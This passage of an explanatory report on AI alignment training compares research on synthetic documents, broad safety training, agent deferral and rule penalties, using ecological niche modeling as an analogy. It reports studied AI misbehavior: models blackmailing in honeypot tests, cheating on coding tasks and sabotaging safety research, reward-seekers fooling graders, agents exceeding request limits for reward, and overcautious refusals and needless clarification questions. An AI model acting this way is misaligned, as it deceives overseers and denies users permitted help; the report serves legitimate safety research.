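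OpenAI took its documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether text about AI changes a model's behavior. The researchers had Claude write 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. For each question, they generated thousands of documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and thousands in which it takes the misaligned one.

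Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch. When good documents made up about 1% of the text, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks, for which they had generated no documents. Bad documents had a smaller effect, raising the share to 51% on the article questions and leaving it unchanged on the textbook ones. The benefit of the good documents persisted through chat training. They didn't test reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and their models were too weak to work as agents.

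OpenAI tested both on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, including reinforcement learning. It left out safety training because that could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

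On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models with good documents ranked first, those with no documents second and those with bad documents last, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The model with good documents and the model with bad documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. Of the other two, the model with good documents did better on a blackmail test, and the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's well-being in difficult tradeoffs. On all seven tests, both did at least as well as the model with no documents.

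The agentic tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly, but their ranking changed from test to test. Training on the good documents, for example, gave the best result on a test of falsifying logs and the worst on a test of checking long documents.

Surprisingly, even bad documents helped. OpenAI suggests that any text about misalignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that later training teaches good behavior more efficiently. The documents may also have made the models better at recognizing tests, a possibility OpenAI did not control for.

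### What could explain the difference

The table compares OpenAI's experiment with Anthropic's document experiments.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it | Scenarios in which an AI makes a good or bad choice, based on test questions |
| Amount | 14 million to 350 million tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Comparison | No documents | No documents, and bad documents |
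| Later reinforcement learning | Harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning |
| Main tests | Blackmail and other honeypots | Multiple-choice questions, chat and agentic tests |

The content of the documents is a more likely explanation than the amount of text, since 14 million tokens of stories were enough to help at Anthropic. Anthropic's documents mostly describe the character of the model being trained and the reasons for its behavior. The documents OpenAI used show various AIs in particular situations, such as a monitor called Astra in a data center. If the persona selection model is right, a document should matter most when the model being trained connects the AI in it with the Assistant.

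Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* gives this some support. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's good traits and tested it in four situations unlike its chat training, including a version of the blackmail test. The documents helped on most of the tests. This result followed many weeks of failed attempts, and early models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The researchers didn't compare documents about Gemini with documents about other AIs, so the explanation remains untested.

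Later training could also explain the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning taught harmlessness, as the documents did. OpenAI's taught other skills, so any effect of the documents had to persist without that support. Developers of current models use both kinds of reinforcement learning, so neither experiment reproduces their full training.

The two companies also ran different comparisons. Anthropic didn't train a model on bad documents, so we can't tell how much of its improvement came from what the documents said about AI behavior and how much came from just training on the subject. On blackmail, however, the two companies' results agree in direction. OpenAI's model trained on good documents did better than the other two, and its model trained on no documents did worst or tied for worst.

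In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested some of these explanations in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers that pick the cheapest crew. They then trained the models on 8,192 assignments where both policies choose the same crew. These assignments taught the task but, like the temperature records above, could not determine the rule behind it.

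The documents determined which policy a model followed on new assignments where the policies disagreed. A 110-billion-parameter model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. But when just 164 of the 8,192 training assignments (2%) favored profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

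Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. Baines and colleagues trained another model on assignments that fit both policies. Charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned from ordinary demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it learned through reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Because the assignments did not favor profit, this suggests that reinforcement learning can weaken the influence of documents even without rewarding the opposite behavior. That may be part of what happened at OpenAI.

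The documents were also less effective for rules that the later training never demonstrated. The assignments in this test clearly favored the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. Charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In an invented programming language, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell during later training.

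Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in simple settings, and they note that frontier developers may have better methods. Still, their results suggest a way to reconcile the two companies' findings. Documents can have a large influence where later training doesn't determine the behavior, but a small amount of contrary data or a different training method can override that influence.

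Filling one gap in the training data also doesn't fill the others. A year after Anthropic published the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four more kinds of failure in frontier agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A developer can train an agent to defer in unfamiliar situations instead of relying on the prior, for example by asking a person or doing nothing. Deferral is the counterpart of truncation, and it likewise avoids some bad outcomes and misses some good ones.

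Truncation makes an agent cautious only if the agent has learned where it may act. If it has instead learned a list of situations in which to refuse, it goes ahead in a new situation because that situation isn't on the list.

The cost of deferring to a person depends on how often the agent asks. Suppose asking costs c, a mistake costs L, the chance of a mistake is p, and the person always prevents the mistake. Asking is then worthwhile when p × L > c. If a question costs $5 of someone's time, an agent about to delete records worth $2,000 should ask when p is above 0.25%. An agent about to send an email that could cause at most a $20 inconvenience should ask only when p is above 25%.

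However, the agent's estimate of p is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. A developer could instead require the agent to ask a question before any high-stakes, irreversible action in these situations, whatever its estimate. But the distance detector described earlier flagged 98% of harmless Swahili conversations, so an agent that asked for help at every flag would be nearly useless to Swahili speakers.

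Training can also make a model ask too many questions. Google DeepMind's researchers trained Gemini on examples of asking for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

Agents more often have the opposite problem. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could put questions to a simulated person, who answered only those that addressed a gap. With full information, four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4–24%.

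Their scoring penalizes both too many questions and too few. Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and the score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80%. If only four of its questions were relevant, its precision is 8% and its score is 14.5%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked too few questions and had a recall of 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant.

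Many gaps appear only after work has started. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. A novelty check on the user's first message would probably miss many situations in which an agent should ask.

An agent also has to recognize that it should decline before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or ask about the other, which differs by a single change, such as a conflicting record. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0. One that acts at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored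 below 50%. Some agents declined only after acting. For example, an agent might cancel a flight, find that it can't book the replacement the user wanted, and then report the problem.

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions and resolving gaps. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. Those kinds of work are fairly similar, so it's unclear whether the skill would carry over to an agent that manages someone's email.

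## Covering the range of conditions

The most direct way to fix a gap in training data is to collect data that fills it. Ecologists know fairly well what goes wrong when their records cover only part of the conditions a species can live in. Several recent experiments test whether broader safety training helps language models. But broader training might also teach a model to seek reward, a risk that has no counterpart in ecology.

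### Niche truncation

Calibration data often stop short of a species' limits, usually because they were collected only up to a political border. Ecologists call this niche truncation. Suppose a tree can grow wherever the mean temperature is between 4 and 18 °C, but the modeler's data come from one country where mean temperatures run from 2 to 12 °C. These data show the tree's cold limit but not its warm limit. The fitted curve might still be rising at 12 °C, or it might bend downward there because the country's few warmest sites happen to be too dry for the tree. In a warmer climate, the rising curve predicts that the tree will thrive at 25 °C, while the bent curve predicts that it will disappear at 14 °C, although it already grows at that temperature across the border.

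In *Effects of restricting environmental range of data to project current and future species distributions*, Thuiller, Brotons and colleagues (2004) fitted the same kind of model for three European tree species to data from the full range of conditions and to data from only part of it. Restricting the data changed the fitted curves most near the upper and lower ends of the range, which matter most for forecasts under a new climate.

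Leaving out records from part of a species' range can change a forecast greatly. *How much do we overestimate future local extinction rates?* (Barbet-Massin, Thuiller and Jiguet, 2010) modeled 179 bird species that breed in Iberia or North Africa, first with only European records and then with records from the whole Western Palearctic, which includes North Africa. For Iberia, the average predicted local extinction rate was 38% with the European records and 12% with the fuller set. Many of the birds already live in North African climates like those expected in Spain and Portugal, but models built only on European records can't reflect this. About two thirds of the loss predicted from the European records therefore resulted from leaving out records from outside Europe, though the true rate isn't yet known and 12% may also be wrong.

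The European data also left out 27 species that breed only in North Africa. Some of these could find a suitable climate in Iberia, so using only European data hid possible arrivals as well as exaggerating losses.

Safety data can likewise cover only part of the range of deployment conditions, as in the earlier example of a model trained on tasks of up to 20 steps and deployed on tasks of 200.

### Pooling native and invaded ranges

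For an invasive species, the modeler can extend the data by adding records from places the species has already invaded. *Predicting current and future biological invasions* (Broennimann and Guisan, 2008) did this for spotted knapweed, a European plant that has spread through North America into climates it doesn't occupy in Europe. Models fitted to the pooled records predicted the North American invasion better than models fitted to European records alone.

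The pooled models did no better in North America than models fitted only to North American records, but they also marked places with a European kind of climate, where the plant could probably spread next. Broennimann and Guisan then projected all the models to 2080 under severe warming. The pooled models left fewer areas with intermediate suitability, which Broennimann and Guisan interpreted as better agreement among modeling techniques. The techniques could agree and still be wrong, and nobody can check the 2080 maps yet.

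This result covers one species, but it fits the simulations by Qiao and colleagues, in which every algorithm improved with more training regions. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a record from the invaded range is a failure found after release. Following the knapweed example would mean adding such failures to the original safety data instead of training on them alone.

### Spread matters more than number

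More records help only if they add new conditions. The formula for the uncertainty of a straight-line fit shows why. If n records have a mean temperature of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, the variance of the fitted line at temperature x is

σ² × [1/n + (x − x̄)² / (n × s²)]

where σ² is the variance of the records around the line. Suppose one team collects 100 records near its research station, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and another collects 20 records along a mountain road, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Both sets have the same mean.

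| Where the modeler predicts | 100 clustered records | 20 spread records |
|---|---|---|
| At the mean temperature | 0.01σ² | 0.05σ² |
| 10 °C from the mean | 1.01σ² | 0.25σ² |

The clustered records give better estimates near the temperatures where they were collected, but much worse ones 10 °C away. The first team would need about 400 records to match the 20 from the mountain road. This comparison still favors the first team, because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship. If the relationship is curved, the clustered records may look straight and not show where the curve turns.

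Ecologists can therefore thin their records in environmental space by dividing it into cells, for example 1 °C wide and 100 mm of rain high, and keeping one record from each. Thinning by distance on the map is a poor substitute, since it could discard a ridge record because it is close to a valley record and keep two distant records from the same climate. Liu and colleagues found that models with more records transferred better, but this doesn't contradict the case for thinning, because larger collections usually cover more conditions too.

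Anthropic's first attempt to train away blackmail resembles the clustered records. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining temptations very similar to those in the honeypot tests. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. The scenarios' narrowness can't fully explain this small drop, because transcripts of the same kind of scenario with more careful ethical reasoning cut the rate to about 3%. The effect of narrowness is clearer on a broader, held-out automated assessment, where training this close to the test did not reduce misbehavior.

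The variety also has to be in the right direction, which a count of prompts or topics won't show. In the linear analysis in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, the guarantee is limited by the direction of surface variation that the training covered least. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 prompts covering 50 topics, all written in ordinary English prose, and users later send the same requests inside blocks of code. Another 10,000 prose prompts won't help, because they add no variation in the direction of code. A few hundred prompts formatted as code might help.

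### Tools that the model never needs

Anthropic's experiment with tool definitions tested one such direction. The original reinforcement learning environments covered many topics, but most had either no system prompt or a short, simple one. (A system prompt is text a developer writes to set out the model's role before the user writes anything.) Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation where helping with the user's harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. They did not change the users' messages.

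The tools in these environments were never useful for the request, and a human was always present, so the environments still differed a lot from the honeypots, where a model works alone and uses its tools. Yet the model improved faster on the honeypot tests when the researchers mixed these environments with the plain chat ones. The difference was small but significant. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

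This training combined harmful requests with tools, which the earlier example of 1,000 safety prompts did not. It also avoided the effort of building a working agent environment.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports the same gap in a model that was already misaligned. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well on tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

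This is worse than no improvement, because a developer who tested only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that making the safety training more diverse was one effective remedy. Their model had learned its bad behavior in agentic coding tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that chat training would leave the same gap in a model without that history, although the Claude 4 experience suggests that it can.

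### How far skills travel between environments

Training in one agentic environment prepares a model better for some environments than for others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this for ordinary skills in five environments: a shopping website, question answering with a search engine, crafting items in a Minecraft-like game, household chores, and moving around a simple grid. They trained two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time and tested them in all five.

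Across the ten combinations, scores rose by an average of 46 points in the environment where the model trained and by about 3 points in the others. The changes in those other environments varied widely. Search training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's shopping score from 29 to 47, while grid training cut it to 10. Xi and colleagues link the differences to the background knowledge each environment requires and to what the agent can observe and do there.

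Differences in difficulty hindered transfer much less. Training only on the easier shopping tasks raised the same model's score on the harder ones from 17 to 78. A developer might therefore gain more by adding a second environment than by covering every level of difficulty in the first.

Xi and colleagues also report that training on a mixture of environments gave consistently good results. As with Qiao's five regions, the test included the training environments, so it doesn't show how well the mixture prepares an agent for environments outside it. The results also don't measure safety. An agent needs new skills to use an unfamiliar website, but it may not need any to recognize that it shouldn't blackmail someone.

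### OpenAI's beneficial traits

Safety behavior transferred much more broadly in an experiment at OpenAI. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about serious risks. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, each with criteria for grading the reply. In one conversation, a user wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots, most of them busy, because a director would like brighter status lights for a tour in 50 minutes. A good reply finds a way to avoid the update or limits it to a few robots that are charging.

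These conversations replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture. The comparison model trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computing. On 53 alignment and safety tests built by other teams or projects, the model with trait training did better on 44, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model also improved on a test of deceptive tool use, although the trait training didn't target tool use.

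Some of the improvement came from refusing more. The trained model's refusal rate was 23.9% on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% on everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

They also trained two narrower versions. One was trained without health or science conversations and still improved on health tests. The other was trained only on health conversations and improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. On a test of whether a model cheats at coding tasks it can't solve honestly, the health-only version's score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher is better.

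The health-only result is a problem for measuring coverage by subject matter, because one subject was enough. The full set of 12 domains may not have done any better, but we can't tell from the published averages because they cover different sets of tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that tests with little in common on the surface may depend on a shared tendency toward honesty. If so, health conversations and coding tests differ in topic but are similar in a way that matters more. Their data only partly support this. Across OpenAI's released models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of just 0.11, and the largest shared component explained 28% of the variation.

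In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate the study with public data. They succeeded with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. OpenAI hasn't published its training environments, so outsiders can't check whether better data would explain the difference.

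### Choosing which situations to train on

Developers cannot train on every situation, so they must choose between the situations that matter most in themselves and those whose lessons generalize most widely. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) studies this choice in an economic model. An agent has a bias, meaning its preferences differ from its trainer's. The trainer picks some situations and prescribes an action in each. The agent shifts its bias partway toward one that would explain those actions, then acts on the shifted bias in all other situations.

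In this model, the trainer should usually over-correct. If an agent takes too many risks, for example, the trainer prescribes more caution than is ideal in the trained situations so that the agent's caution is closer to ideal in the others. The trainer should also choose training situations partly for how they affect behavior in other situations. But if the trainer can use only a small share of situations, choosing the individually most important ones works almost as well.

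The advice changes if the trainer doesn't know how the agent will generalize. In one version of the problem, the trainer prepares for the worst case among many possible kinds of bias, including some that training could remove completely. Planning for generalization then has no value, and the best policy is to train on the situations with the highest direct stakes. Under an even more pessimistic objective, the best policy can be to under-correct or not to train at all. Over-correction would also produce some of the extra refusals that OpenAI measured, which a developer would have to count as a drawback.

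### Why variety could favor reward-seeking

The main objection to broad training is that it could strengthen whatever works in every environment, including a habit of working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that, across many environments, habitually reasons about wanting high reward and acts on that reasoning. Such a model may behave perfectly while a grader rewards good behavior, but it has no other reason to behave well when there is no grader or when it can fool the grader.

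The post sets out a toy model in which every attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking reasoning or does not. The expected reward in an environment is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the others. The post calls l the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to the next. If training follows the slope of R, each step changes the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p / (1 − p)), in proportion to

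p × (1 − p) × (s − l)

Reward-seeking grows when it earns more reward than the local habits do, but it grows very slowly while it is rare. Meanwhile, the local habits improve with practice. In a single environment, they often come to earn as much reward before reward-seeking becomes common, and from then on it has no advantage.

Training in several environments can change the result. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1 of 1,000 attempts and earns 0.9 everywhere, while local habits earn 0.5 at first. Each training step changes the log-odds by exactly the product above and closes 1% of the remaining difference between s and l in that step's environment. Reward-seeking reasoning carries over completely between environments, while local habits don't carry over at all. The total budget is always 15,000 steps, divided equally among the environments.

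| Number of environments | Steps in each | Reward-seeking attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 750 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 500 | Over 99% |

With 30 environments, the habits local to each are reinforced in only one training step in 30, so they take 30 times as long to catch up. Meanwhile, every step strengthens reward-seeking. The numbers are invented, but the abrupt change is typical of this kind of feedback, because the more common a habit becomes, the more often it is reinforced.

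The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher the threshold number of environments. In this example, the threshold is about 25 for a starting rate of 1 in 1,000 and, with enough training steps, would be about 250 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relation, which is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The relation also appears in simulations where the environments differ in difficulty and in how much they resemble each other.

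Evolutionary biologists have long used the same arithmetic. The product p × (1 − p) × (s − l) is the covariance between an attempt's reward and whether the attempt involves reward-seeking. The Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next, uses a covariance like this to measure selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a language model learning to solve grade-school math problems, and it accurately described how the model's internal features changed. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether training strengthened or weakened it, though the size and timing of the change varied.

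In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research built a more general framework for these pressures. They predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. They have checked the framework against real training runs, but even if it is useful for measuring how traits spread, more varied training may not produce reward-seekers in practice.

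That depends on two conditions the toy model assumes. Reward-seeking must earn more reward on average than the alternatives and transfer at least as well. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same could be true of honesty. If a general habit of honest work earns as much reward as reward-seeking and transfers as well, variety gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. The post lists other unrealistic assumptions, such as sorting all reasoning into two kinds and assuming that no learning carries over between them.

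There is little direct evidence on how the variety of training conditions affects transfer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that later training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Both studies compared models by how much training they had received, not by how varied it was.

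### Which kinds of variety escape the objection

The formula suggests that variety is most dangerous when a developer adds many unrelated tasks, each with its own grader, and when guessing what the grader checks earns more reward than doing the task. Collections of coding and reasoning environments can meet both conditions, and Kutasov and colleagues note that developers are expanding them quickly. Leaving out safety environments wouldn't avoid the problem, because the other training would still be varied.

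Training on varied documents and demonstrations is the most direct way to avoid rewarding a model for reasoning about its reward, because this training involves no reward. A demonstration can still teach reward-seeking if its author reasons about the grader, so developers would need to filter those demonstrations out. Baines and colleagues' results also suggest that later reinforcement learning can override what a model learned from documents.

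Another fairly safe kind of variation changes the setting but keeps the right response the same, as Anthropic did by adding unused tools. Refusing a harmful request is the same skill whether or not the prompt lists a calendar tool. In the toy model's terms, the local habit isn't really local, so practice in one version closes the gap between s and l in all of them. Thirty versions of one environment therefore act more like one environment than thirty. This argument fails if the grader has a flaw that the model can exploit in every version, such as giving high scores to any reply that mentions ethics.

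The remaining option is to improve the graders so that reward-seeking earns no extra reward. If a grader is hard to fool and gives good work full marks, s − l is close to zero and additional environments add almost nothing to the push. OpenAI's trait study gives some indirect support. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. With the trait rewards, it improved significantly on seven. So variety alone wasn't enough, and the benefit depended on what the grader rewarded.

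The trait-trained models also cheated less at coding, whereas we would expect a crude reward-seeker to cheat more. A subtler one might have learned that graders penalize cheating, and the tests weren't designed to tell the two apart. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would build environments where they know how much reward-seeking increases reward, give a model some initial tendency toward it, and train copies on larger and larger subsets of the environments. If the objection is right, reward-seeking should take over from weaker initial tendencies as the subsets grow.

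## Showing where the behavior should stop

Even broad training data can fail to show where a behavior should stop. A training set with thousands of refusals covers many situations in which the model should refuse, but it may include few similar situations in which the model should comply. Ecologists face this problem with presence records, which come only from places where the species lives.

### Why presences alone don't locate a limit

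If a beetle has been recorded only in places between 10 and 20 °C, hotter places might be unsuitable for it. It's also possible that the region has no hotter places, that the beetle never reached them, or that nobody looked there. Some methods use only the presence records, for example by drawing a box around them in environmental space. Elith points out that these methods can't distinguish conditions that suit a species from conditions that are common in the landscape.

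Most methods therefore compare the presences with a second kind of data:

- Absence data come from places where surveyors looked for the species and didn't find it.
- Background data are a sample of the conditions available in the region, whether or not the species lives there.
- Pseudo-absence data come from places without records that the modeler treats as absences.

Some ecologists use "pseudo-absence" and "background point" interchangeably, as Phillips, Dudík and colleagues do in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* (2009). Elith keeps them apart because a pseudo-absence implies that the species isn't there, while a background point implies nothing about the species. She prefers background data, which require fewer arbitrary decisions.

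Absences are also less reliable than presences. Peterson and Soberón (2012), in *Integrating Fundamental Concepts of Ecology, Biogeography, and Sampling*, note that a presence record misleads only if someone misidentified the species or got the location wrong. An absence can mislead if the species never reached the place, people wiped it out there, or surveyors overlooked it. Elith still considers true absences worth collecting, since they show where people have looked.

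### One beetle and three backgrounds

The choice of background area can change the fitted model a lot. Suppose the beetle lives in a mountain range, can reach all of the range and its foothills, and can't survive above 20 °C. Of its 100 records, 80 are from places at 10–15 °C and 20 from places at 15–20 °C. A simple model, loosely similar to Maxent, scores each temperature band by dividing its share of the records by its share of the background. The table gives each band's share of the background, followed by its score.

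| Temperature | Share of records | Background within 1 km of records | Background from mountains and foothills | Background from whole continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 °C | 0% | 0%, no score | 0%, no score | 70%, score 0 |
| 10–15 °C | 80% | 80%, score 1.0 | 40%, score 2.0 | 24%, score 3.3 |
| 15–20 °C | 20% | 20%, score 1.0 | 30%, score 0.7 | 3%, score 6.7 |
| 20–25 °C | 0% | 0%, no score | 30%, score 0 | 3%, score 0 |

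With the narrowest background, the model finds neither the beetle's preference nor its limit. When the background covers the mountains and foothills, the model finds the limit at 20 °C and rates the cooler band three times as highly as the warmer one. When the background covers the whole continent, the model rates the warmer band twice as highly as the cooler one, because the continent has many cool places that the beetle never reached, and these lower its rating of cool climates.

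The continent also makes the test too easy. A crude rule that predicts the beetle everywhere above 10 °C misses the limit at 20 °C. If we treat the background points as absences, this rule has a true skill statistic (TSS) of 0 in the mountains and foothills but 0.70 on the continent. Adding the correct limit raises the TSS to 0.30 in the mountains and foothills but only to 0.73 on the continent, so a modeler who tested on the continent would hardly notice whether the model had found the limit.

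This mistake is easy to make. Maxent samples its background from everywhere the map layers cover, so a modeler who supplies world maps for a South American species is assuming that the species could have reached anywhere on Earth.

### The area a species could have reached

Barve and colleagues (2011) recommend in *The crucial role of the accessible area in ecological niche modeling* that modelers fit, test and compare models within the accessible area, which is everywhere the species has been able to reach over the relevant period. To illustrate, they created a virtual species whose suitable area was the 5% of North America with a climate most like that of Lawrence, Kansas, and split this area with an imaginary barrier. They then took 14 records from the northeastern side of the barrier and fitted Maxent models with six backgrounds, ranging from the suitable area alone to that area enlarged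 by 60%.

Each background produced a different map. A background limited to the suitable area contained no unsuitable places, so the model could only fit noise.

Barve and colleagues then kept one model and its test records fixed and widened only the test area. The model was no better than chance when they enlarged the suitable area by 0% or 5%, significantly better at 10–20%, and very significantly better at 40–60%. They point out that the absence of polar bears from the tropics is obvious but hardly useful to know.

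Estimating the accessible area isn't simple. Modelers can use known biological regions, project a first model onto past climates and add some distance for dispersal, or simulate the species' spread directly. Using biological regions is easiest. Projecting a first model is somewhat circular, because the modeler has to fit that model before knowing the accessible area.

In *Selecting pseudo-absence data for presence-only distribution modeling*, VanDerWal, Shoo and colleagues (2009) varied the background area for 12 species from the Australian Wet Tropics. Models performed best with an intermediate area. As the area grew, the models became simpler until two variables dominated them, perhaps because a couple of coarse variables are enough to tell a rainforest from a desert. Wider backgrounds also led to larger predicted ranges. Barve and colleagues note that Anderson and Raza found the opposite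 for mountain rodents, so a modeler can't assume that too wide a background always causes the same error.

More recent evidence suggests that a background that is too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow. In *A test of species’ mobility hypothesis in ecological niche modeling*, Feng fitted models for 87 hummingbird species with backgrounds extending from 5 to 5,000 km around the records. Average performance rose quickly as the background widened, then leveled off between about 40 and 150 km, depending on the measure and the test. Accessible areas that other ecologists had drawn by hand did about as well as the best distances, but usually not better. Very wide backgrounds mainly reduced specificity, and only when Feng tested the models inside the accessible area. All the tests used held-out records of the same species in their known ranges, so they don't show which background is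 best for a model applied to a new continent.

Even the right accessible area doesn't help if it contains none of the suitable area's limits. Saupe, Barve and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in niche and distribution model performance*, found that a model's success depends on how the suitable and accessible areas overlap, while the size of the training region had less consistent effects. Peterson and Soberón summarize this work as covering four arrangements of these areas, two in which niche models can succeed and two in which they rarely beat chance.

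If a species can live everywhere on its island, no model can estimate from the island's records how much heat the species can stand, as with the tree's warm limit in the earlier example of niche truncation. Adding the mainland doesn't help, because the sea kept the species from reaching it. A model can therefore estimate the niche's limits only if they occur in the part of the calibration region that the species could have reached.

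### The same action, allowed and forbidden

In safety training, the cases where a language model should go ahead serve the same purpose as background points in a niche model. If a developer mixes refusals of bomb-making requests with recipes and homework help, the language model can tell them apart by topic alone, just as a niche model can easily separate polar bear sightings from background points in the tropics. The language model might then refuse to tell a farmer how to store fertilizer safely. If the developer trains only on refusals, the data don't show where refusal should stop.

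The most informative data are paired cases, in which the same action is allowed in one context and forbidden in another. For example, an agent may delete a customer's records if the customer has asked for this, but not otherwise. AgentAbstain, described earlier, uses pairs like these to test agents. Developers can decide the right response in each case and label it accordingly, whereas ecologists can rarely be sure that a species is absent from a site.

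*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) used such pairs to study how reinforcement learning affects an agent's respect for limits. In one type of task, the agent completes computing jobs on a local machine or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software doesn't block extra ones. Extra requests get more real work done, so they earn more reward.

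Each task has to meet two conditions:

1. The agent can reach the basic goal without breaking a rule.
2. At least one plan that breaks a rule earns more than every plan that doesn't.

To verify the first condition, Shen runs a compliant plan through the same tools the agent will use. For the second, Shen calculates the highest reward any compliant plan could earn, or an upper bound on it, and then runs a rule-breaking plan that earns more (a profitable violation).

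Many tasks also have a second version with the same job, tools and scoring but a larger allowance, so 17 requests might be a violation in one version and acceptable in the other. A language model writes up each task as a realistic workplace assignment. The collection has more than 800 tasks of eight main types, including allocating resources, repairing software and monitoring services.

### A penalty for breaking the rules

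Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, in two ways. One version received only the task reward. The other received

task reward − λ × I

where I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Undoing the damage later doesn't remove the penalty.

Let V_c be the highest reward a compliant plan can earn and V_s the highest that a rule-breaking plan can earn. The penalty makes the best compliant plan the better choice when

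λ > V_s − V_c

For example, if the best compliant plan earns 0.7 and the best violation earns 1.0, the penalty must be greater than 0.3. With a penalty of 0.2, the violation would still earn 0.8. Shen used a penalty of 1, which would reduce the violation's reward to 0.

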